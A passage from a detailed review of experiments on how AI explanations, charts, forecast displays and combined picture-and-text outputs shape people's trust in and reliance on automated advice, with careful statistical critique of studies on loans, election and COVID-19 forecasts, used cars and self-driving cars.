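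Explanations made people much more willing to give up their own answers. Participants who saw only the AI's advice kept their answer 57 percent of the time when they had been right and the AI disagreed. This fell to 29 percent with the dashboard and 11 percent with the GPT-4 chatbot. These percentages are imprecise because the AI was wrong about only three applicants, but the drop is large. Participants who had been wrong switched to the AI's right answer 35 percent of the time with advice alone and 48 to 60 percent with explanations, though only one of the scripted chatbots was significantly better than advice alone. The two changes largely cancelled out, and overall accuracy was between 62 and 67 percent in every group.

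In the questionnaires, people with the dashboard or a scripted chatbot rated the system as more understandable and predictable than people who saw only the advice, but there was no detectable difference in how reliable and competent they thought it was. So explanations raised perceived understanding and reliance without a detectable rise in perceived reliability, much like the charts in the hiring experiment. He and colleagues write that the chatbots brought better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but those differences were not significant.

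The 245 people who had explanations also varied in how much they felt they had understood, and He and colleagues correlated this with their decisions.

| What people did | Perceived understanding | Tested understanding | Perceived reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Decided correctly | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
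| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | −0.29 | −0.30 | −0.20 |

People who felt they understood more tended to agree with the AI more, but their decisions were hardly any better. People who scored higher on the test of understanding agreed with it even more, and they made better decisions because they also accepted more of its good advice. Both groups were more likely to abandon a right answer when the AI was wrong.

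Participants could score well on this test of understanding without understanding the AI, so the results don't show that real understanding helps and the feeling of understanding doesn't. Participants named the three facts about the applicant that had most influenced their own decision, and He and colleagues compared these with the facts that had most influenced the AI, according to SHAP. Suppose a participant has always believed that credit history matters most in lending, and the AI relies on it too. She will score well even if she never opened the dashboard. She will also tend to agree with the AI, which will improve her decisions because the AI was right more often than people working alone. A test in which participants predicted the AI's answers to new applications would separate people who understood the AI from people who already weighed applicants the way it did.

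The measure of perceived understanding also has a weakness. It was a single statement that the explanations had helped people "improve and/or reinforce" their understanding of the influential features. People could agree with it out of politeness, or disagree because they had already understood the features.

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, which led people to rely on the AI too much. The people who talked to the GPT-4 chatbot fit this idea best. They scored lower on the test than the other groups given explanations and were the most likely to abandon a right answer. But unlike Kim and colleagues, the researchers did not ask anyone to rate their understanding before and after being tested, so the illusion is their interpretation of the results and was not measured.

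### Explanations with nothing behind them

A more direct way to find out whether trust requires understanding is to give people an explanation they can't learn anything from. Suppose the bank told its applicant, "We refused your application because our algorithm assessed it as unsuitable." This has the form of a reason, but it only repeats the decision. In *The impact of placebic explanations on trust in intelligent systems*, Eiband and colleagues (2019) called such statements placebic, after placebo pills. They found that these statements could affect trust about as much as real explanations did, according to a summary in *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023).

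That result suggests that people respond to being given a reason, whatever its content. But bad explanations can also do harm. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), 60 students reviewed 40 photographs that a supposed AI system had labelled as cats or dogs. One group saw red boxes marking sensible features such as ears and snouts, another saw boxes marking the background or a patch of fur, and a third saw no boxes. The labels were right 95 percent of the time for half the students and 70 percent for the rest.

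Because the students could tell cats from dogs, they could see how often the system was right. They then looked at 50 new photographs and predicted whether the system would label each one correctly, and finally estimated its accuracy as a percentage. On both measures, students who had seen the senseless boxes thought the system less accurate than students who had seen none, although it had been right equally often for both groups. Sensible boxes did not make it seem more accurate than no boxes.

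The researchers held the system's visible accuracy constant, so this is unusually clean evidence that the quality of an explanation can change perceived reliability. The size of the effect is uncertain because each of the six groups had only ten students. An experiment this small could easily have missed a modest benefit from sensible boxes, so the lack of one is weaker evidence than the harm from senseless boxes.

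Nourani and colleagues say that the students with senseless boxes underestimated the system, which is true judging by its past record. But they may have had good reason to be pessimistic. A system that identifies dogs by the trees behind them could do well on 40 photographs and badly on the next 50. Someone who notices this and expects more errors is using the explanation as intended, as a warning that a track record alone can't give.

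Spillner and colleagues tested false explanations that were harder to recognise as false. Eighty people listened to clips of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, read the lyrics, and guessed whether each song had come first or last. They then saw an AI system's predictions and could change their answers. The system was fake, and the researchers had set its predictions to be right exactly half the time. Half the participants also saw written reasons for each prediction. The researchers had picked a line of the lyrics at random and told ChatGPT to write an explanation as though that line had determined the prediction. They call these bogus explanations, meaning that they sound plausible but have no connection to how a system reached its answer.

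According to the article, people with the bogus explanations said they trusted the AI more but followed it less. If so, stated trust and reliance moved in opposite directions. The figures are much less dramatic:

| | Without explanations | With bogus explanations |
|---|---|---|
| People who changed at least one answer to match the AI | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Average share of disagreements in which people switched | 8% | 8% |
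| Median trust score, from −2 to 2 | −0.55 | −0.22 |

Chance could easily account for the differences. Only 31 of the 80 people filled in the trust questionnaire, and both groups had negative scores, so the group that "trusted more" was only slightly less distrustful. The group with explanations had also guessed better before seeing any advice (70 percent right, compared with 63 percent) and so had more reason to stick to their answers. The experiment gives no good evidence that bogus explanations raise stated trust or lower reliance.

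Of the 23 participants who commented on how plausible the explanations were, 16 called them plausible, although six of those had reservations, mostly that the AI had too little information. The researchers had told participants that the AI used only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics, but no one pointed out that some explanations contradicted this by praising a singer's delivery or an upbeat tempo.

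### Why bad explanations have different effects

The three results are less contradictory than they look, because the participants had very different chances of noticing that something was wrong.

| Explanation | What a viewer could notice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reasons (Eiband and colleagues) | That the reason added nothing, but no false claim | Trust similar to that with real explanations |
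| Boxes in senseless places (Nourani and colleagues) | The fault itself, by looking at the photograph | Perceived accuracy fell |
| Plausible invented reasons (Spillner and colleagues) | A mismatch with what the AI supposedly knew | No clear change in trust or reliance |

A viewer doesn't need technical knowledge to see that a box around a patch of grass is no reason to call an animal a dog. The students clearly saw this, since they rated the senseless boxes as much worse explanations than the sensible ones. To notice the problem with the Eurovision explanations, a participant had to remember what information the AI had and compare it with a fluent paragraph about something else.

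Even a visible fault may go unnoticed unless something draws attention to it. In the hiring experiment, the bars could have exposed the wrong scores, yet people who saw the bars followed those scores more closely. In the experiment with cats and dogs, Nourani and colleagues asked the students after every photograph how well the highlighted area explained the answer, so the students had to think about the explanation's quality 40 times. It is unclear whether they would have rated the system lower without those questions.

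The choice of measure also matters. Spillner and colleagues asked participants about trust and measured whether they changed their answers. Participants made their own guesses before seeing the AI's predictions, and most never changed any of them. When hardly anybody follows the advice, an explanation can do little to reduce reliance further, even if it changes people's opinions. Nourani and colleagues asked only what people expected of the system. The students could already see which animal was in the picture, so they didn't need the system's advice and lost nothing by considering it unreliable. Neither experiment can show what people would do if they doubted an explanation but had no better way to decide.

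### Whether short experiments exaggerate the illusion

These experiments may make people look more gullible than they are. The British quiz took about 13 minutes, and the image studies averaged between 7 and 14. As in the experiments on readability, participants encountered each system only once and lost nothing by misunderstanding it. A doctor or loan officer who works with the same display for months might discover what it leaves out. Kim and colleagues describe their set-up as "far from real-world uses" and say that an ideal study would involve people who need the system for their work. Slack and colleagues also call their tasks artificial, but they argue that a model fails a minimum standard if people can't do even these.

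Kim and colleagues also deprived participants of knowledge they would normally have, by choosing bird species that most couldn't identify and hiding the names of the predictions. They partly tested whether this mattered by telling some people what was really in a photograph of an everyday object. This did not help them choose the right explanation, and their scores were slightly lower. But a bird expert would know far more than a single correct name.

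More time and involvement do not seem to be enough on their own. In the 2025 loan study, the group using the GPT-4 chatbot spent the longest, 62 minutes on average, and all participants earned a small bonus for each correct decision. Yet this group was the most likely to abandon right answers for wrong advice. He and colleagues also asked people whether their understanding had improved over the ten applications. Those who thought it had were more likely to agree with the AI, but the difference in how often they decided correctly was not statistically significant. This evidence is only indirect, because the study covered about an hour of use rather than months and the researchers did not assign people to spend more or less time.

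Feedback may do more than practice to correct the illusion of understanding. In the image studies, people's ratings of their understanding barely changed after they did the task but fell when they learned their scores. If so, the illusion should fade for weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether a forecast was right. It could last a whole career for loan officers, who find out late or never whether their judgement was right.

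Laboratory conditions could also make people look *more* careful than they are. Xuan and colleagues offered "cannot infer" as an answer to every question, which reminded people that information might be missing. The loan applicant looking at her chart at home gets no such reminder.

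## Experiments with charts, maps and forecasts

Researchers who study charts can control difficulty more tightly than researchers who study AI explanations. They can blur some dots or add a line and leave the rest of the display alone. But many of their charts show only data, not predictions. Trusting such a chart means trusting the figures or whoever published them, which may differ from judging how often a system is right.

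### Scatterplots made harder to read

Elhamdadi and colleagues applied the fluency theory to scatterplots of invented data, with no predictive model. They degraded each plot in six ways: blurring the dots, making them half transparent, outlining them, adding gridlines, doubling the range of the axes, and pushing the dots together. Then 624 people imagined they had tickets for an event and divided the tickets between two companies that offered to sell them. One company presented its strategy in a plain scatterplot and the other in a degraded one.

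The company with the plain plot received an average of 51.8 percent of the tickets. It scored 3.89 for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.68 for the other company. A gap of that size (a d of about 0.17) means that a randomly chosen rating of the first company would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the second about 55 percent of the time.

The evidence for the ticket result is weaker than reported. The reported p-value is 0.4 percent, but the test treated the two companies' shares as independent, even though each person's shares had to add up to 100. Testing whether the plain company's average share differs from 50 percent gives a p-value of about 4 percent.

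It is also unclear whether the degraded plots were harder to read. In a separate experiment, 612 people estimated what percentage of the dots lay within a given price range. The degraded plots changed the average error by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance, and people did not rate them as significantly harder. The slight fall in trust may therefore have another cause. A company that publishes a blurry chart may seem careless, and pushing the dots together altered the data, which could have made the company's case look weaker.

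### Simple and complex charts

In *Vistrust*, Elhamdadi, Stefkovics and colleagues (2023) showed each of 543 Americans an interactive chart of recorded COVID-19 data, again with no predictive model. Some saw the same figures labelled as crop diseases in Croatia, in case opinions about COVID-19 affected the answers. The simplest line chart had two lines, the moderate one added a confidence interval (a band showing the uncertainty around a line), and the most complex one had six lines. The simplest bar version was two separate charts, the moderate one used stacked bars, and the most complex one had six categories.

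Trust in the line charts fell as they became more complex, but trust in the bar charts did not. The researchers suggest that complexity mattered less for the bar charts because people liked them less to begin with.

However, the trust measure included the statement "I find it easy to understand this visualization". Judging by the reported statistics, the main test covered nine ratings at once, including sliders from "unclear" to "clear" and from "ugly" to "pretty". Elhamdadi and colleagues attribute the effect of complexity to the clarity ratings. Much of the fall in "trust" for complex charts may therefore be a fall in perceived clarity. Perceived clarity and trust were only modestly related. Among people whose other ratings were the same, an extra point for ease of understanding went with an extra 0.14 points on "I trust this visualization".

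Participants rated the underlying data separately, and complexity lowered these ratings for both types of chart. Agreement fell most for the statements that the data was "unbiased and trustworthy" and that its source was clearly displayed. The source was equally visible on every chart, so participants may have overlooked it on the more complex ones.

Another study seems to show that viewers can find charts less understandable without finding them less trustworthy. In *The Gulf of Interpretation*, Knoll, Möller and colleagues (2025) showed charts from news media and public agencies to 42 people, from school students to pensioners. Only one of the eight charts included a forecast, comparing the European Union's population in 2022 with a projection for 2100. The charts' creators had labelled four of them simple and four complex. Participants rated the complex charts as less understandable (p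 = 0.0005), but their ratings of trustworthiness did not differ detectably between the two groups (p = 0.95).

A p-value of 0.95 means that chance alone would nearly always produce a gap at least this large, not that there is a 95 percent chance of no difference. The sample is so small that the study could still have missed a real effect.

The study may have been too small to detect an effect of chart complexity on trustworthiness ratings. Participants wrote 184 interpretations of the charts, which suggests about 92 ratings for each group of charts. On that assumption, a random rating of a simple chart was higher than a random rating of a complex one 64 percent of the time for understandability and 50 percent for trustworthiness. The trustworthiness figure has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 42 to 59 percent, which includes the 55 percent from the scatterplots. If complexity had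 an effect of that size, a study this small would miss it about four times in five. This rough calculation treats all the ratings as independent, although each person gave several.

The results still suggest that trust changed less than understanding did, since 64 percent lies outside the interval for trustworthiness. In contrast, the average ratings rose and fell almost together across the seven AI charts that Truss and colleagues tested. Trust may have changed less here because the charts gave people other reasons to trust them. Participants often said that a chart was trustworthy because it named its source. The labels also didn't reliably match how difficult participants found the charts. Participants were confused by a chart of the gender pay gap that was labelled simple, partly because it didn't explain the term.

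Viewers also use cues that have little to do with difficulty. In *Subjective visualization experiences*, Koesten, Dimmery and colleagues (2023) found that the direction of the bars in charts of invented weather data, horizontal or vertical, could affect perceived trustworthiness more than a note naming the source. Being easy to read can even make a chart seem less trustworthy. When McKinley, Pandey and Ottley (2025), in *Trustworthy by Design*, asked 40 people why they trusted some charts more than others, many mentioned clarity. But some were suspicious of infographics, which can be very readable, because they saw them as attempts to influence opinion.

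### A forecast with two likely outcomes

A new display can lower trust because it takes more effort to read or because it shows that the prediction is uncertain. Viewers may be right to trust an uncertain prediction less, but trusting a prediction less because its display is hard to read is a mistake, since clutter usually has no bearing on whether the prediction is right.

Suppose a forecasting system gives a storm a 60 percent chance of missing a town, which would get 5 mm of rain, and a 40 percent chance of hitting it, which would bring 80 mm. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A shopkeeper's street floods if more than 50 mm falls. One display shows only the average:

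0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 80 = 35 mm

A forecast of 35 mm of rain is easy to read and suggests that the shop is safe, but neither possible outcome would bring that amount. A display of both outcomes shows the shopkeeper that there is a 40 percent chance of a flood. If sandbags cost €300 and a flood would cost her €5,000, she should buy them, because her expected loss without them is 0.4 × €5,000 = €2,000.

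When a viewer sees that a storm could hit or miss, she should become less confident that she knows how much rain will fall. But she has no reason to think worse of the system, whose 40% forecast is accurate if the storm hits in about 40 of every 100 cases like this. A researcher who asks only "How much do you trust this forecast?" can't tell whether her answer is about the rainfall or the system.

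Suppose the researcher also draws a cluttered version of each display and asks four groups of viewers to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident they are about the rainfall.

| What the display shows | Clear version | Cluttered version |
|---|---|---|
| Average only | 80 | 72 |
| Both outcomes | 60 | 52 |

The clutter lowers confidence by 8 points, although it adds no information about the weather. The second outcome lowers it by another 20, which is justified. A researcher who compared only the clear average with the cluttered pair of outcomes would find a drop of 28 points and could not separate the two causes. The moderate line chart in *Vistrust* has this problem, because its confidence interval added both clutter and information about uncertainty.

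People may make the wrong decision even when a display shows both outcomes clearly. *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 500 participants, in which people predicted hypothetical events from either two or four forecasts. Many tried to average the forecasts by eye, while others picked one and ignored the rest. Some relied on incidental visual features, such as the point where two forecasts crossed.

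Either of the first two strategies would mislead the shopkeeper into leaving her shop unprotected. If she averages, she again expects 35 mm, and if she picks the likelier outcome, she expects 5 mm. Averaging makes more sense when several forecasters have estimated the same quantity, because their errors may partly cancel out. A viewer therefore needs to know whether the lines on a chart show different forecasters' best guesses or different futures that one forecaster considers possible.

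### Up to fifteen forecasts at once

The most detailed experiments on this used charts of different forecasters' best guesses. *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2022) used real forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States from November 2021, all produced by predictive models. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 16 charts, rated the trustworthiness of each from 0 to 100, and said whether deaths would rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks. One chart had a single line for the median forecast (half the forecasts were above it and half below). Another showed a 95 percent interval, a band that should contain the true figure 95 percent of the time. The rest had between 2 and 15 lines, each from a different research group.

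In the second experiment, about 100 people saw forecasts closer together, while two other groups saw the same charts with an extreme forecast added. The table compares each display with the 95 percent interval. The last column covers the first experiment and uses a scale from −1 (everyone predicts a fall) to 1 (everyone predicts a rise). Deaths did fall, so a larger number means more accurate predictions.

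| Display | Trust, forecasts far apart | Trust, forecasts close together | Shift towards the actual trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median line only | −10.5 | −9.1 | 0.00 |
| 2 forecasts | −35.9 | −21.6 | 0.12 |
| 5 forecasts | −26.4 | −11.8 | 0.68 |
| 7 forecasts | −23.2 | −11.7 | 0.45 |
| 9 forecasts | −19.5 | −13.6 | 0.54 |
| 15 forecasts | −18.6 | −19.5 | 0.49 |

People trusted the interval most and the median line second, although these displays led to some of the worst predictions. When the forecasts were far apart, trust was lowest with two shown, rose as more appeared, and levelled off somewhere between six and nine forecasts. When they were close together, trust did not clearly level off.

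Trust may have risen because the forecasts appeared to agree more, rather than because there were more of them. In the first experiment, Padilla and colleagues started with forecasts that covered the widest range, including the most optimistic and the most pessimistic, then added others to fill in the middle. Two forecasts therefore looked like a flat disagreement, while fifteen looked like a rough consensus with a few outliers. The second experiment supports this explanation. Two forecasts that were close together reduced trust much less, and trust recovered mostly when a third was added. In the groups that saw an extreme forecast, trust again rose as the number of forecasts grew, levelling off after seven if the extreme was a best case and after five if it was a worst case.

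If so, the low trust in two forecasts was reasonable, because two groups of experts disagreed and the viewer had no way to tell which was right. "Unsure" is a sensible answer to conflicting evidence, and more people gave it when asked about the trend with two forecasts than with the interval or the median line.

Clutter alone also seems to lower trust. When the forecasts were close together, trust was about 8 points lower with 15 lines than with 7, although the additional lines stayed within much the same range. Only 29 percent of people in that group could count the 15 lines to within one, compared with 70 to 91 percent in the first experiment. Because 7 was the most trusted number of lines, the comparison may exaggerate the drop in trust.

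In the first experiment, half the people saw lines in different colours and half saw grey ones. Average trust was lower with colour (45.0) than without it (49.8), although people counted the coloured lines slightly more accurately. This effect of colour is harder to explain by effort. Perhaps the colours drew attention to how much the forecasters disagreed.

The last column of the table measures whether people's predictions came true, not whether they read the chart correctly. Someone who read the median line correctly would still get the trend wrong if the median forecast was wrong. Deaths fell by 32 percent in the two weeks after the forecast, so anything that made viewers more optimistic improved their scores. Charts with an added best case did better than charts with an added worst case, but the order might have been reversed if deaths had risen. The score also leaves out everyone who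 answered "unsure". For these reasons, the score is weak evidence that additional forecasts improve understanding.

A third experiment, with 800 people, changed only the label on the band, which appeared as a 99, 95, 50 or 25 percent interval. People still trusted the band highly when it was labelled 50 or 25 percent. The true figure will probably fall outside a 25 percent interval, so anyone who trusts that band to contain it has misread the chart. Trusting the forecaster could still be reasonable, because a forecaster who publishes a 25 percent interval may be honest.

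High trust in simple displays may also affect what people do. Padilla and colleagues describe an experiment in which Leffrang and Müller asked people to estimate COVID-19 hospitalisations before and after seeing a forecast. People who saw many possible paths moved their estimates towards the forecast less than people who saw a single line or an interval.

### Election forecasts and their results

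*In Dice We Trust* (2024), by Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, compared four ways of presenting the same kind of forecast, whereas the COVID-19 charts differed in how much disagreement they revealed. The researchers simulated American presidential elections with a statistical model and ran three experiments with 498 people in total. In each of an experiment's ten elections, participants saw the forecast, decided whether to vote, and then learned who had won. They could choose between forecast websites, so the researchers could measure both what people said about a website and whether they went back to it.

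One website had a written summary and another had intervals. A third used a dot plot, in which each dot stands for one equally likely result, so a viewer can count how many dots show each candidate winning. The fourth, called Plinko, showed balls bouncing down a pegboard and piling up into a dot plot. Over the ten elections, viewers kept the most trust in the text and the dot plot, and substantially less in the intervals and Plinko.

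Intervals were the most trusted display in the COVID-19 experiments but did poorly here. They may have done better earlier because they hid disagreement that the other charts showed. Comparing Plinko with the ordinary dot plot comes closer to testing the effect of effort, because the animation takes longer and ends in much the same picture. But viewers may also have found a bouncing ball a frivolous way to present an election.

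Whether the forecast had picked the winner also had a large effect on trust. A wrong forecast is a reason to trust the forecaster less, but often only a weak one. If an honest forecaster gives the favourite an 85 percent chance in each of ten unrelated elections, at least one favourite will lose about 80 percent of the time:

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

A viewer who abandons a forecaster after the first upset would therefore abandon most honest forecasters. Yang and colleagues showed viewers the result against the range of forecast outcomes, to make clear that an upset had always been possible. On average, this made little or no difference to trust. In their summary, they also report that people's stated trust in a display differed from how they behaved towards it.

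*Swaying the Public?* (2023), an earlier experiment, used forecasts of real elections. Yang, Cai and colleagues modelled the 2022 races for state governor and followed people before and after the vote. They tested a single dot plot, a pair of dot plots, a pair of interval charts, and Plinko. Seeing a forecast could increase trust, and the single dot plot increased it most after the elections. The interval charts had the strongest effects overall, including on emotions, which is another reason not to generalise from their poor results in the simulated elections.

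### Whether visible uncertainty looks honest

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a trial on the BBC News website. The researchers added uncertainty to short news texts, either in words or as a range of numbers. The texts reported facts and statistics, not AI predictions. Numerical ranges had only a minor effect on trust. People's existing opinions about topics such as immigration affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

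In a follow-up with 10,519 people, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) measured trust in a number separately from trust in its source. They found that giving a range around a COVID-19 statistic slightly lowered the perceived trustworthiness of the number but had no detectable effect on trust in the source.

The most recent study, *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (Srivastava, Lei and colleagues, April 2026), found a larger effect with maps. It showed 161 Americans six maps of the United States on subjects such as housing and crime. The maps showed data and involved no predictive model, and a circle on each state represented its figure. For 79 participants, the circles had fuzzy edges, and a legend explained that a fuzzier circle meant a less certain figure. The researchers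 had invented these levels of uncertainty. Participants rated how well twelve adjectives, such as "accurate" and "honest", described each map.

The fuzzy maps got lower trust ratings, with an odds ratio of 0.37. The article describes viewers as 62.8 percent less likely to give these maps a higher rating, but that figure is the drop in the odds, not the probability. If half the ratings of the ordinary maps reached a certain level, about 27 percent of the ratings of the fuzzy maps would, a fall of a little under half. Trust was lower still on maps where most states were highly uncertain.

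Ratings for "accurate", "correct" and "error-free" fell the most, while those for "fair" and "honest" did not change significantly. Readers seem to have doubted the figures more than the mapmaker. At least part of the lost trust was justified, because the legend showed that the figures were uncertain. Disclosing this uncertainty did not detectably make the mapmaker seem more honest.

Fuzzy edges also make a circle harder to measure. The scatterplot experiment used blur only to make the dots harder to see, but the maps used it to show uncertainty. Because the most uncertain maps were also the fuzziest, the map experiment cannot fully separate the effect of showing uncertainty from the effect of making the circles harder to measure. The pattern of adjectives suggests that showing uncertainty did have an effect.

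Srivastava and colleagues call low uncertainty "trust-neutral" because trust in maps with mostly low uncertainty did not differ significantly from trust in maps that showed no uncertainty. This is another null result from a small sample. The estimated odds ratio was 0.61, and its p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.27 to 1.4. Showing low uncertainty could therefore reduce trust considerably, leave it unchanged or raise it a little.

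*Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study, followed gig drivers who used an AI tool that estimated their earnings. Different versions of the tool showed the uncertainty in these estimates in different ways, but trust scores did not differ significantly between them. Drivers relied on the tool more when they thought its estimates were accurate, even after the researchers accounted for trust scores. Perceived accuracy predicted their behaviour better than the general trust score did.

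In ASU News' *Showing uncertainty should build trust* (2026), Srivastava describes the map results as a dilemma for communicators, because if showing uncertainty lowers trust, "there's no reward for including it". That is true for a mapmaker who only wants to be trusted. The shopkeeper might well trust the forecast of 35 mm more than the one with two outcomes, but only the second would give her a reason to buy sandbags.

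## Experiments with outputs that combine pictures, text and numbers

Someone buying a used car checks the photographs for dents and worn seats, and the specifications for the mileage and the year. A multi-modal system, which handles several types of information, can use both to give a single assessment of the price. The assessment is easy to read, but the buyer can't tell which source it came from. Researchers have tried showing viewers more about how such combined answers are produced, mostly with used cars, self-driving cars and questions about pictures.

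### How several sources become one answer

A system can combine different kinds of evidence simply by adding their scores. Suppose it scores a car's photographs at +3 and its specifications at −1, where positive scores favour "reasonable price". The total is +2, so the verdict is "reasonable". Another car gets 0 for its photographs and +2 for its specifications, and receives the same verdict. A buyer who sees only the word "reasonable" can't tell that the photographs decided the first case and contributed nothing to the second.

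Many modern systems don't have a separate score for each input. The meaning of a photograph can depend on a number. Worn seats are normal in a car that has done 200,000 kilometres, but in one that has supposedly done 20,000 they suggest that somebody has tampered with the odometer. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *MultiViz*, call this a cross-modal interaction. A model has learned one if its output can't be written as g₁(photograph) + g₂(mileage) for any functions g₁ and g₂, which means that part of the verdict can't be attributed to either source alone.

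High accuracy also doesn't show which type of data a model relied on. Mishra and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on several types of data often rely on whichever is easiest to learn from. For example, some models that answer questions about pictures work mostly from the wording of the question.

For their used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues asked the language model GPT-5.1 to judge a car's price from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone, and from both together. A viewer who sees "photographs: reasonable; specifications: overpriced; overall: overpriced" may conclude that the specifications outweighed the photographs. But the separate verdicts show only how the model answers when it has one source, and it may have used that source differently when it had both.

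### Four displays of the same advice

The experiment involved 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or evaluating used cars but did not do so professionally. They judged whether the asking prices in 16 real listings, collected in June 2026, were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had already determined the right answers. The AI's overall verdict was right for 12 of the 16 cars.

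The photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed for eight of the cars and disagreed for the other eight. Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right for six of the eight cars in each group. Agreement between the assessments therefore did not indicate whether the verdict was right.

Each participant saw one of four displays. The percentages for following and overriding in the table come from the article's breakdown of all decisions.

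| Display | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Overall verdict and separate assessments | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with written reasons | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| All three assessments, each with written reasons | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues pooled the displays with and without written reasons. Participants who saw the separate assessments followed correct advice more often (74.7 percent, against 69.8 percent without them), but they also overrode wrong advice less often (35.8 percent, against 41.9 percent). The net gain in correct decisions was about two percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

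Written reasons increased how often people followed correct advice by about as much, from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, and the fall in overriding was too small to distinguish from chance. As a result, correct decisions rose by about three points. This gain was significant on the researchers' planned one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, but borderline on the usual two-sided test.

People who saw the richest display made more correct decisions than those who saw the plainest. They were more willing to agree with the AI, but hardly any better at telling when they should. They followed 77.4 percent of the right advice and 64.6 percent of the wrong advice, a gap of about 13 points. With the plainest display, people followed 67.8 and 56.2 percent, a gap of about 12. Simply copying the AI would have made people right 75 percent of the time, and no group came close to that.

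### When the richer display would do harm

The overall accuracy of people's decisions depends on how often the AI is right. If r is that share, people's accuracy is r times the rate at which they follow right advice, plus (1 − r) times the rate at which they override wrong advice. With an AI that is right 75 percent of the time, this gives the two figures in the table:

Plainest display: 0.75 × 67.8 + 0.25 × 43.8 = 61.8 percent

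Richest display: 0.75 × 77.4 + 0.25 × 35.4 = 66.9 percent

The richest display adds 9.6 points when the AI is right and subtracts 8.4 points when it is wrong. If r is the share of cases in which the AI is right, these effects cancel out when 9.6r = 8.4(1 − r), which gives r = 8.4 / 18 ≈ 0.47. If people kept the same habits, the richest display would lead to worse decisions than the plainest whenever the AI was right less than about 47 percent of the time.

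A display that increased how often people followed right and wrong advice by the same number of percentage points would break even when the AI was right exactly 50 percent of the time. The richest display's break-even point is very close to this. For the separate assessments alone, the pooled figures give a break-even point of about 55 percent, so adding them would do harm even if the AI were right slightly more than half the time.

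Both figures are rough. Each group received wrong advice only 240 times, so the true fall in overriding between the plainest and richest displays could be anywhere from about zero to 17 points. A 17-point fall would put the break-even point at around 64 percent. The assumption of fixed habits is also doubtful, since people who kept getting bad advice might start to follow it less. These participants could not adjust because they never learned which verdicts were right.

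Few companies would knowingly sell a system that is right less than half the time on a yes-or-no question, but one that is right 75 percent of the time overall may do much worse on some cases, such as vintage cars or unusual imports. The richer display could lower accuracy on those cars even while it raised the average.

### Agreement as a cue

The separate assessments affected decisions only when they agreed with each other:

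| | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agreed, but people could not see this | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Assessments agreed, and people could see this | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Assessments disagreed, but people could not see this | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Assessments disagreed, and people could see this | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Mishra and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They expected people to treat a visible conflict as a warning, and thought visible agreement would add little because a single verdict already looks unanimous.

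Agreement between two sources is often good evidence, which may be why people responded to it. Suppose two sources each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. Both are right 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). They therefore agree 58 percent of the time, and when they agree, they are right in 49 out of 58 cases, or about 84 percent. But if they always make the same mistakes, they always agree, and they are still right only 70 percent of the time.

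Two assessments from the same language model are probably only partly independent, because they use different evidence about the car but share the model's training and therefore many of its errors. People are not good at allowing for this. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), cited by Mishra and colleagues, found that people treated agreement between sources that depended on each other as independent confirmation, even after being told that only independent support should count.

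Participants may have reasoned soundly. Outside the experiment, agreement may well be linked to accuracy, and nobody told them that the researchers had removed that link. The result shows that a designer can make people follow a system more often by displaying agreement, whether or not the agreement is linked to accuracy.

It is harder to explain why visible disagreement had no effect. The display didn't show what a conflict implied about the overall verdict. The photo-based assessment also tended to rate prices as reasonable, so viewers may have learned to discount it when it conflicted with the specifications. The written reasons didn't help, because each supported its own assessment and the researchers had excluded any mention of conflict from the overall explanation. Some participants may not have looked at the separate assessments; the researchers did not record whether they did. Conflict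 may also have made some people more cautious and others more inclined to accept the overall verdict as the tie-breaker, leaving the average unchanged.

People overrode wrong advice more often for cars whose assessments disagreed, even when they couldn't see the disagreement. This may be because those listings looked odd. However, each set contained only eight cars with wrong advice, so a few unusual listings could have produced the difference.

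Participants also rated their trust and mental effort at the end, but the article reports only their decisions. Agreement may therefore have made the AI seem more reliable, or it may have left people's opinion of the system unchanged and made them feel that the question was settled.

### What a self-driving car shows its passengers

Passengers in a self-driving car have little time to study a display, and they have to take in pictures, symbols and sometimes speech at once. The car can show them three kinds of information: what it has detected, what it predicts other road users will do, and its planned path. Researchers usually measure how this information affects passengers' trust, mental load (how much effort the display takes) and situation awareness (knowing what is going on around the car). Passengers' ratings of their own awareness are a form of perceived understanding.

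Almost any display seems to be better for trust than none. *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021) used virtual reality to test four ways of showing passengers what the car was responding to. All four increased trust and perceived safety compared with no display, but hardly any differences between them were significant. The experiment had only 20 participants, so it could have missed fairly large differences.

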